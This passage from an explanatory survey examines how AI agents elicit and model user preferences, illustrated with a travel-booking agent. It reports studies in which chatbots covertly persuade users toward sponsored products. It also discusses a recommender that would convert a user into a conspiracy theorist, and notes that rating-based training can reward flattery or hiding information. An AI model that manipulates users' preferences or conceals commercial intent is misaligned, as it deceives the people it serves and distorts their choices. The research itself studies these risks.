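Some of that increase is a real benefit of asking. The assistant followed the preferences people had stated, while the other group got recommendations based on randomly chosen preferences and so had more reason to request changes. But the time difference also appeared for recommendations with no errors, which suggests that people checked less carefully after being asked. They also pointed out only 23% of the errors in the part of the task that a question had covered, compared with 37% of errors elsewhere.

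A question can therefore make the traveller less likely to correct the record. If the agent asks whether she prefers a morning or an evening flight and then books a morning flight with a forbidden four-hour layover, she may notice that the time of day is right and approve the booking. The agent would then record her approval as evidence that she accepts long layovers.

An agent's suggestions can have a much larger effect when they are meant to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so random choices would land on a sponsored book 20% of the time.

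| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

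Persuasion had a large effect on how often people chose a sponsored book, and listing sponsored books first had a small effect. The labels made no statistically significant difference.

Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. People who had been persuaded kept their book about as often as the others, which the researchers take as a sign of real conviction. But only 30–39% of people in each group kept the book, so most valued their choice at less than a dollar. People who hardly care which book they get should be easy to persuade. Persuading the traveller to spend an extra $1,000 on flight C would probably be harder.

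Chatbots can change people's opinions about public policy too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people talked to a chatbot that argued for more defence spending, one that argued for less, or a neutral one. Preferences about defence spending changed by significantly different amounts across the three groups, but views on schools, crime prevention and other spending didn't. An agent could therefore shift one entry in a preference record while the others still look normal.

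### Features that need an example or an explanation

An agent can't avoid all influence by asking only short, neutral questions, because some people need help before they can answer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, borrow a distinction from economics to describe the help they need:

- A person can state her preference about a *search feature* as soon as someone asks. For the traveller, price is one.
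- She needs to see examples before she can judge an *experience feature*, such as how cramped a seat looks.
- She needs an explanation before she can judge a *credence feature*. One example is a self-transfer, where she holds two separate tickets and the second airline may owe her nothing if the first flight is late.

The CoPref model tracks which features a user has an opinion about. The list starts with a few features and grows each time the agent mentions a new one in a suitable way. A question is enough to add a search feature, but asking "Do you mind self-transfers?" adds nothing if the user doesn't know what self-transfers are.

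Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, every feature was easy for some participants and hard for others, so an agent can't rely on one fixed list of features to explain.

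These percentages show only that people typed something when asked again. The researchers didn't check whether people would give the same answers later, and some answers may have been non-attitudes. The study also didn't include people who asked for help but had to answer without it, so it can't show how many would have typed a preference anyway.

Saracay and colleagues then used CoPref to build a benchmark called CoShop. An agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the features it has learned to judge. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

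When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all of the shopper's preferences at the start, it was right 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the shopper form them, the two found the target only 27.6% of the time. The highest result for any of the five models tested, on any catalogue, was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. Newer models may do better.

Much of the difficulty comes from the need for examples and explanations. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% across the three catalogues when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some features also needed examples or explanations. The models showed examples but often described only the features the shopper already knew about. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 also used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said.

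Replacing one model's descriptions of its example items with complete ones raised its average success rate from 36% to 46%. Examples also made the shoppers better judges. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the right item among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but in 9% of conversations the shopper saw the right item and chose another.

CoShop's shoppers are easier to help than real people in that they need to hear about a feature only once and never forget or reconsider. But they may be harder to help in other ways, because the researchers sorted features by comparing each customer's purchases with the catalogue, which produced some odd results. For all 100 book buyers, for example, the author's name counted as a feature that needed a technical explanation.

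A more basic limitation is that each shopper has a correct answer, the target item, from the start. When she learns about a feature, she always forms a preference that matches that item, so the agent can't lead her to want the wrong thing, even if it fails to teach her. A real traveller who asks what a self-transfer is might be told "It saves you $200, and most people make the connection" or "If the first flight is late, you could lose the second ticket." Both answers may be true, but which one she hears could change which flight she wants.

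### Which of her preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Models of an agent that makes a series of decisions usually score every step with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can then change both the state of the world, s, and what she wants. The probability of each combined result is

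T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

The main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. He currently values each one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further one at +100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

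A travel agent could face a similar decision. Suppose the traveller always flies economy, but the agent could talk her into business class, and one such flight would make her want it every time. After paying the higher fare, she would be $300 worse off per trip by her present tastes and $200 better off by her new ones. She will take ten trips. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an agent:

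| What the agent maximises | Does it talk her into business class? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction by her tastes at the time of each trip | Yes: −$300 + 9 × $200 = $1,500 | It gains by giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by her final tastes | Yes: 10 × $200 = $2,000 | It ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Satisfaction by her initial tastes | No: 10 × −$300 = −$3,000 | It holds her to old tastes after she has good reason to change |
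| Satisfaction by the tastes she would have had without the agent | No, if she would have stayed with economy | It can't help her improve on those tastes |
| Satisfaction at the time, with no effect on her tastes allowed | No | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction on the next trip only | No: −$300 | It overlooks later harm |
| Satisfaction by tastes that the designer considers correct | It depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which tastes are correct |
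| An outcome at least as good as inaction by all the tastes she could have | No | Inaction may be the only option left |

It may seem right to keep her in economy but wrong to keep her from trying an overnight flight, even if the numbers are the same. Suppose she dreads overnight flights, but taking one would show her that she sleeps well on planes. The values could match those for business class: $300 worse by her present tastes and $200 better by her later ones. An agent with any of the five objectives that keep her out of business class would also not persuade her to try the overnight flight, even if she would be glad of it for years. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own example, too, changing the story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

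Relying on the traveller's initial tastes doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The traveller could have the opposite problem to the one in the table. If the agent learned her tastes while she loved business class, it would keep trying to talk her back into it after she decided to save money.

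Planning less far ahead reduces the agent's incentive to influence her. If it considered only two trips, booking business class would mean a $100 loss, judged by her tastes at the time, so the agent would leave her alone. However, some kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, and a system that looks only one step ahead won't account for that loss.

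The last objective in the table is the one Carroll and colleagues designed to be safest. They call it *ParetoUD*, for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A plan π qualifies as unambiguously desirable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by a person in state θ. The agent then picks a qualifying plan that no other qualifying plan improves on for one θ without being worse for another. This lets it change her preferences when every version of her would approve. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing.

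Doing nothing is also hard to define for an agent that asks questions. If the agent stays silent about layovers, the traveller may form her preference from the airline's website, where the airline sets the default order and has its own interests. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution where it is especially hard.

They conclude that developers have to choose between adding value conservatively and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They also argue that existing training methods already make this choice implicitly. People rate a language model's answers after reading them, which resembles using their final preferences, so a model can earn higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

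### Limiting the agent's influence

Kanwal and Tran think that agents will inevitably affect people's preferences, and propose restrictions on how they do it. An agent should leave people with no more factual errors than they started with, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. It should act in ways they will later endorse, and should not change their preferences too far or too fast. The proposal is theoretical, and leaves open how to measure most of these things.

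Keeping options open is the easiest of these to apply to flights. If the agent books A but estimates a 23% chance that B would suit the traveller better, a ticket she could exchange for B for free would be worth up to $37 more to her than a fixed one, provided she noticed the mistake in time. But the exchange option won't protect her if the agent has changed her tastes, because she won't want to use it.

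Endorsement on reflection has a similar weakness. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider taking the dollar. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest stood by a choice that the chatbot may have made for them. Judging the agent by what the traveller endorses later is also close to using her final tastes, which reward the agent for changing her. This is why Kanwal and Tran also limit the total amount of influence. (*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that reflecting on trade-offs makes people's stated preferences more stable, but a preference can be stable and still come from the agent.)

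To limit influence, a developer needs to know what the person would have wanted without it. Nobody can observe that for one traveller, but a company could estimate it across many by randomly varying the wording, the order of the flights or the suggested price, and measuring how much the answers change. If people who first see $800 value an hour at $30 more, on average, than people who first see $300, the question accounts for that $30 difference.

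Balanced examples are another partial remedy. Each question in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues gave a benefit and a drawback for each of two options. The agent could describe a self-transfer in the same way: "It saves $200, but if the first flight is late you may have to buy another ticket." This makes the question fairer but doesn't make people check the result, since the participants who read less carefully had all answered balanced questions. The agent should therefore show the traveller her firm requirements again beside the flight it proposes and ask her to confirm each one.

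For an expensive booking, the agent can also ask about the same trade-off in two ways. It might ask whether she would pay $400 more to arrive seven hours sooner, and on another day whether she would accept seven more hours of travel to save $400. If she prefers B both times, the wording probably isn't the reason. If her answer changes with the wording, the agent should record both answers with their questions instead of averaging them into a single dollar figure.

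## Formal representations other than a single utility function

An agent that stores two conflicting answers, such as the $80 and $50 an hour that two methods gave for the traveller, no longer has a single utility function. B ranks first at $80 and A ranks first at $50, but C ranks last at both. The agent can therefore rule out C without deciding which figure is right.

A single utility function requires her preferences to be complete and transitive, and over gambles it also requires continuity and independence. Most alternatives drop one of these conditions. They can represent answers that a single function would distort, but they usually make it harder for the agent to pick a flight.

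### Sets of utility functions

The agent can store a set U of utility functions and treat option x as at least as good as option y only if

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Suppose the traveller would certainly pay $25 to save an hour, certainly wouldn't pay $150, and has no settled view in between. In the additive model, this puts her price weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8:

| Price weight | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
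|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

B beats C throughout the range, so the agent can discard C. A loses to B at one end and beats it at the other, so those two are unranked. A and C are also unranked, so the agent would have to consider C again if B sold out.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without it. His version still uses one function, which gives a higher number to whichever gamble a person prefers. But it can also give different numbers to gambles she can't compare, so an agent can't recover her preferences from the numbers. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent her preferences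 exactly, including which gambles she can't compare, if those preferences meet the other standard axioms.

An unranked pair differs from a tie. If the traveller were indifferent between A and B, taking $50 off A would make them prefer A. But when an hour is worth anything from $25 to $150, B could be up to $225 worse than A or up to $650 better. With the discount, B could still be up to $275 worse or $600 better, so the pair stays unranked. A single utility function can't represent this, because it would have to give A and B the same number, and then any discount would break the tie.

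The minimax regret method also uses a set of utility functions, but it assumes the traveller has one true function that the agent doesn't know, so more questions would narrow the set. If she has no settled view, more questions may only push her into constructing one. To elicit a set, the agent can ask for two prices, one she would certainly pay and one she certainly wouldn't, and accept "I can't say" for anything in between. The set often leaves several flights to choose from, so the agent needs another rule to pick one. The more attributes she is unsure how to trade off, the more flights will be left.

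### Swapping a ticket twice

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they allow a series of reasonable choices to leave someone worse off. Suppose the traveller has a ticket for A, and the airline offers to exchange it for B if she pays the difference in fares. She can't rank the two flights, so she may accept. The airline then offers to put her back on A and refund the difference, minus a $50 fee. She can't rank B against A with a fee either, so she may accept again. She now has her original flight and $50 less, which is worse than where she started under every function in the set.

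This is milder than the trader's trick on someone with cyclic preferences, because she preferred each new ticket to the one she held, while the traveller's preferences don't require accepting the offer.

She can avoid the loss by remembering which options she has given up and refusing any option that is worse than one of them by every function in the set. After exchanging A for B, she can keep B, but she can't pay a fee to get A back. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended such a rule. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on such arguments to conclude that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility.

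The rule makes her choices depend on history. Under it, someone who received B as a gift may pay to switch to A, but someone who gave up A for B may not, even though both hold the same ticket. An AI agent following the rule must also remember rejected options between conversations. If it starts each session with an empty memory, the airline can collect the fee every time.

### Constraints and priorities

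Some preferences are requirements. If the traveller has to be at a wedding at noon on Saturday, no discount makes up for landing Saturday night. As with GUIDE's hard rules, the agent can store this as a *hard constraint*, which removes every flight that breaks it and leaves the others unranked.

To find constraints, the agent can ask what a traveller would refuse at any price. People may say "never" when they mean "I'd rather not", so the agent should test each answer against a realistic alternative, such as "What if every flight that arrives by Friday costs $2,000 more?" Constraints also exclude options that barely violate them, so a $1,500 limit rules out a perfect flight at $1,501. A traveller who sets enough limits may have no flights left.

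A constraint can also cover a series of trips, as in "no more than one overnight flight a week". A reward function that scores each step on its own can't express this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest expressing such constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events.

A *lexicographic* order ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. It compares options on the most important attribute first and uses the next one only to break ties. If price comes first, A beats B, and a 60-hour flight at $899 beats A.

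No utility function can represent this order if price and time can take any value. Each price would need its own range of utility numbers, so that shorter flights could score higher than longer ones at the same price. The ranges for different prices couldn't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other range contains. But there are more possible prices than there are fractions. Airlines charge in whole cents, so in practice a very large weight on price gives the same ranking.

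Lexicographic orders are easy to elicit because the agent needs only the order of the attributes and which direction is better on each. However, they can require absurd choices. If getting to the wedding comes first and money second, the traveller should pay any fare to raise her chance of arriving on time by one in a million. The continuity axiom rules out this kind of preference.

### Conditional preferences

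The traveller's preference for one attribute can depend on another, as with the hotel and the rental car. She might say, "If the flight is overnight, I prefer an aisle seat, but during the day I prefer a window."

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, designed a way to store such statements. CP stands for conditional preference, and each statement applies when everything else is equal. A CP-net is a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to any others that depend on it, and a small table of preferences for each attribute:

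| Attribute | Depends on | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Nothing | Day over overnight |
| Seat | Departure | Day: window over aisle. Overnight: aisle over window |
| Fare | Nothing | Low over high |

To find the best combination, the agent goes through the attributes in the order of the arrows and picks the preferred value each time. Here that gives a day flight, then a window seat, then a low fare.

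Comparing two particular tickets is harder. One ticket beats another if the agent can turn the worse ticket into the better one by changing one attribute at a time, with every change an improvement. At the same fare, a day flight with an aisle seat beats an overnight flight with a window seat. Changing the window seat to an aisle seat is an improvement because she prefers the aisle on overnight flights, and changing the overnight flight to a day flight is another. But the CP-net can't rank a day flight with a window seat at a high fare against an overnight flight with an aisle seat at a low fare, because it doesn't specify how much more she would pay for a day flight.

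A single utility function could fit all of these statements, but unlike a CP-net, it would also rank the last pair, which she has said nothing about.

CP-nets need few questions when most attributes depend on only one or two others. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each depending on at most two others, the tables have at most 40 rows, compared with 1,024 complete combinations. But searching for a chain of improvements can take very long in large networks. The ideal combination may also be unavailable, and the agent then has to choose among flights that the CP-net may leave unranked. UCP-networks, an extension that Boutilier helped develop, make any two flights comparable by adding utilities to the tables, but the agent has to elicit those numbers too.

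### Distributions over utilities

Answers can also conflict because they come from different situations. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who depend on the grant.

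The same thing can happen with a single person. Suppose 70% of the traveller's trips are holidays, when an hour is worth $50 to her, and 30% are for work, when it is worth $250. The agent asks her to compare the three flights before many trips but doesn't record what each trip is for. Adding the value of her time to the fare gives these total costs:

| Flight | Holiday | Work | Average | Borda count |
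|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $8,400 | $4,200 | 0.70 |
| B | $2,450 | $7,050 | $3,830 | 0.50 |
| C | $2,900 | $6,900 | $4,100 | 0.30 |

The *Borda count* is an option's average chance of winning a comparison with another option. Flight A has the highest Borda count because it wins every comparison before a holiday, but it is the worst on average. Compared with B, it saves her $50 on each holiday and costs her $1,350 more on each work trip.

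When every pair of options is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the options by total wins, because at the best fit each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this also holds when the answers come from different hidden contexts, so fitting one score per option always ranks the options by Borda count, which would put A first here.

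This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Otherwise the two can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a spread of scores. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

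P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Options whose results vary with the hidden context should get a large σ. To check a whole dataset, one can calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options' means. The rest is variation within options, which suggests that something is missing from the data.

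They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. For half of the dataset, raters had picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. A model trained on only the helpfulness data had an r² of 0.89, and one trained on only the harmlessness data had 0.77. A model trained on both, without labels to distinguish them, had only 0.53, and this drop revealed the hidden context.

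Using the spread of scores can also make decisions more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. An ordinary model trained on both halves of the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. For a distributional model, the rate was 32% when comparing average scores, but 13% when comparing the 1st percentile of each answer's score distribution. With the percentile comparison, the distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

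An agent can't tell from a wide spread what context is missing, and it may not be able to work out the distribution from choices between pairs. Suppose one traveller ranks the flights A, B, C on half of her trips and C, B, A on the other half. Another alternates between A, C, B and B, C, A. Both split evenly on every pair, so their answers look the same, although B is the safe compromise for the first traveller and C for the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a proof that comparisons of two options can't identify a mixture of preferences like this, and that rankings of at least three options are necessary. The agent could therefore sometimes ask the traveller to rank all three flights. If it suspects that the purpose of the trip matters, it can ask about that and store one value of time for holidays and another for work.

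### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose the traveller puts price first but ignores fare differences of up to $50, in which case she takes the faster flight. She is choosing among A and two new flights:

| Flight | Price | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 30 hours |
| E | $940 | 28 hours |
| F | $980 | 26 hours |

She picks E over A and F over E, because each costs only $40 more than the alternative and is two hours faster. But F costs $80 more than A, so she picks A over F. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would need u(E) > u(A), u(F) > u(E) and u(A) > u(F). Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose between gambles this way. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that such cycles can arise when different aspects of the options matter in different comparisons. Here, time decides the first two comparisons and price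 decides the third.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles by giving each option several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, option i has two numbers, x_i and y_i, and its score against option j is

s(i over j) = x_i·y_j − y_i·x_j.

The usual Bradley–Terry curve then turns this score into a probability. If every option has the same y, the score depends only on the difference between the x values, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A cycle arises if A, F and E are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with their coordinates as x and y. A then scores 0.87 against F, as does F against E and E against A, so each flight has a 70% chance of beating the next.

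Such a model requires more answers, because the agent can no longer infer how A compares with F from the other two comparisons, and twenty flights make 190 pairs. The model also gives no highest-scoring flight to book, so the agent needs another way to choose.

### Choosing when every option loses to another

One solution is a *minimax* rule that treats the choice as a game. The agent picks a flight, possibly at random, and an imaginary opponent who knows the agent's probabilities picks the flight most likely to beat it:

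choose the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π over π′),

where π and π′ are ways of choosing, including random ones. Unlike minimax regret, the rule uses only the chance of winning each comparison and needs no utilities.

Suppose the traveller picks E over A 60% of the time, F over E 60% of the time and A over F 90% of the time. If the agent always books the same flight, that flight will lose to one of the others at least 60% of the time. If it instead books E with probability 2/3, and A and F with probability 1/6 each, its choice wins half the time against any of the three flights. Against F, for example, the chance is 1/6 × 90% + 2/3 × 40% + 1/6 × 50% = 50%.

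Developers can use this rule for a chatbot that gives many different answers, but the traveller may not want an agent to pick her ticket at random. The rule also treats a 60% win the same whether it reflects a difference of $5 or $500.

The agent doesn't need to randomise if one option beats every other. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found such a winner among the language models it selected from Chatbot Arena, even though the votes contained cycles among other models. Similarly, if the traveller prefers B to A, E and F, the agent can book B despite the cycle among those three.

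### Do people's choices need models with cycles?

Some people seem to have cyclic preferences. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate such preferences from random mistakes. They found that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations in two datasets could not be explained by any model with transitive preferences and random errors.

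Cycles are harder to establish from choices alone. Researchers usually test *weak stochastic transitivity*, which holds when a person who picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, also picks i over k at least half the time. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that failing to find a violation doesn't show that the condition holds, and proposes a test that can provide positive evidence for it. Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 comparisons of each pair, far more than a traveller would answer.

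Even if cycles exist, a model that allows them may not predict new choices any better. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and reported that models with cycles predicted unseen votes almost no better than models without them. This fits Xing's finding that cycles accounted for only a small part of the variation in those votes. But the votes come from many people, so cycles in individual preferences could cancel out.

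Bakshi and colleagues found a different problem with using one score per option. When two language models were closely related, voters favoured the better one more often than the scores predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their votes, excluding ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A likely reason is that similar options share most of their features, so the few differences stand out. Bakshi and colleagues multiply the score gap by a factor k for related models:

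ln(P / (1 − P)) = k × (s_i − s_j).

For two versions of the same model, k was 1.37, which raises a predicted 70% win rate to 76%. The full correction, which also models ties, adds only four to six parameters and roughly halves the error in the odds between related models. The identical tickets at $1,299 and $1,300 are an extreme case of the same effect.

Cyclic models have done slightly better on reward-model benchmarks. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined an ordinary score with a cyclic part, so that the model could always represent one answer that beats everything in a cycle. These are the average scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers. The last two columns give the better of two model sizes:

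| Language model used | One score | Cyclic model | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The combined model gained about one percentage point. The benchmark doesn't track any one person's choices, so it can't show whether the gain came from cycles in anyone's preferences. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences, where Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing, but they built that dataset to contain cycles.

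A cycle can also appear when every underlying preference is consistent. Suppose the traveller flies alone, with her family and for work equally often. From best to worst, she ranks the original flights A, B, C when she is alone, B, C, A when she is with her family, and C, A, B when she travels for work. Over all her trips, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

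Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, model choices as a mixture of consistent rankings. When they applied this model to human answers about whom a runaway car should sacrifice, they found three rankings. The largest accounted for 59% of comparisons and tended to favour children and pregnant women. Another, at 26%, favoured people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single score did, but that test used language models' choices, not people's. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors can look like a mixture.

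*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead keeps a single score and corrects or down-weights comparisons that conflict with a trusted model. This is sensible for mistakes, but it would erase the difference between the traveller's preferences for work trips and for holidays. An agent that serves only her can show her the three conflicting choices and ask what differed between them. If she misread a fare, it can correct the answer, and if the trips had different purposes, it can store a separate ranking for each purpose. It needs a cyclic model only if she stands by all three choices for the same trip.

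The agent can also combine representations. When planning a trip, for example, it can apply the user's hard constraints first and then the price weights for that kind of trip.

| Representation | What it can express | Questions it needs | How the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of utility functions | Pairs she can't rank | Prices she would certainly pay and certainly refuse | Drop options that another beats under every function, then use a further rule |
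| Hard constraints | Requirements that nothing can outweigh | What she would refuse at any price | Remove options that break a constraint, then rank the rest another way |
| Lexicographic order | Strict priorities | The order of the attributes | Compare on the first attribute and use later ones to break ties |
| CP-net | Preferences that depend on other attributes | Her preference on each attribute, for each relevant condition | Pick the best value of each attribute in turn, or look for a chain of improvements |
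| Distribution over utilities | Value that varies with hidden context | Comparisons on many occasions, including rankings of three or more | Use the average, or a low percentile to be cautious |
| Cyclic pairwise model | Preferences that go in a circle | Repeated comparisons of many pairs | Choose the option that beats all others, or use the minimax rule |

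## Preferences recorded as text, reasons and values

Weights, constraints and CP-nets all require someone to translate the traveller's wishes into a formal structure. A language model can also work from a paragraph of ordinary prose, such as this one:

> On work trips I'll pay about $80 to save an hour, because I'm useless in meetings when I'm tired. On holiday I'd rather save the money. I want a window seat unless I ask for an aisle.

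To judge a new flight, the agent gives the model this profile and the flight's details, and asks whether she would accept it. The model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and the agent can use the probability of "yes" as a score. That score measures how sure the model is of her answer and, like her choice rates, doesn't measure how much she cares.

The traveller can read and edit the profile, and her edits take effect the next time the model reads it. Predicting how a sentence will affect the agent's bookings is harder. If she deletes the sentence about holidays, the agent could show her which of last year's trips it would now book differently.

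### Scoring behaviour from a conversation

The system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* keeps a whole conversation instead of a short profile. In its first study, people watched a computer-controlled character pick apples on a small grid, where three other characters had orchards of their own. Each person taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour:

1. The system groups recorded episodes by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group.
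2. The person explains in a few sentences whether the character behaved respectfully.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others.
4. The person responds, and can go back and reassess the episodes.
5. The model judges a new set of episodes and asks about the one it is least sure of.
6. To score later behaviour, the model reads the whole transcript and picks the likelier of "respectful" and "disrespectful".

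In step 5, the model's uncertainty about an episode is

1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|,

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when the model is certain.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system, gives an example of step 3. The model generates a guess that a person cares about whether the character stays in its own orchard, and then a question about whether picking up garbage or stealing apples matters too.

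Twenty-one people took part in the apple study. Nine others taught the system how a driverless car should choose between groups of people to endanger. After the conversation, everyone labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used up to 30 of each person's labels to train ordinary reward models, and tested the conversational system on 20 scenarios. They also tested a version that saw the person's explanations but skipped the reflection in steps 3 and 4.

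| Method | Examples per person | Accuracy, respect | Accuracy, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with reflection | 4 (respect) or 6 (driving) | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Reward model for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One reward model for everyone | 30 | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50% in both studies. The conversation did best in the study of respect, where people disagreed most. Participants used 12 different features between them, and only one pair relied on the same set, so pooling their labels did not help. People agreed more on the driving dilemmas, and the ordinary reward models did much better there, though they had the advantage of receiving each dilemma as a list of 26 relevant numbers. When the researchers gave them pictures instead, the individual models' accuracy fell to 67%.

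The conversation needed few examples but took a long time. In the driving study it averaged over 18 minutes, while people labelled fast enough to produce 30 labels in about seven minutes. They may have labelled faster because they had just spent the conversation thinking about the subject. The language models in these studies, such as GPT-3.5, are several generations old, and a current model would probably apply the same transcript more accurately.

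The benefit of reflection is harder to interpret, because people labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. Several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If a suggestion changed both what someone told the system and how they labelled the scenarios, the system would score well partly because it had influenced them. But only eight of the 30 participants chose to reassess their first examples, so the change was probably small for most.

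### Turning weights into sentences

An agent can also start from choices and write the sentences itself. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons to pick each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. The model compares options on each dimension, and they find a direction in the numerical representation of the options that matches those comparisons. A person's weight on "emotional depth" therefore has both a number and a description.

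In their experiments, people made 20 choices between films or between responses to a moral dilemma. After each choice, some saw three statements about what the choice implied. One group could confirm or remove each statement. Another could change its level, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The program then picked the weights θ that minimise

(misfit to the choices) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖² + (μ/2)·‖θ − θ̄‖²,

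where θ̄ contains the weights implied by the person's edits. The λ term discourages large weights, and μ sets how strongly the edits count. At μ = 0 the program ignores them.

| Change in accuracy on choices left out of the fitting | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding confirm-or-remove edits | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
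| Adding changes of level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also predicted at least as well as an equal number of unnamed ones chosen to capture as much of the variation between options as possible. In these two domains, making the record readable did not reduce accuracy. The edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, which is when a travel agent would need them.

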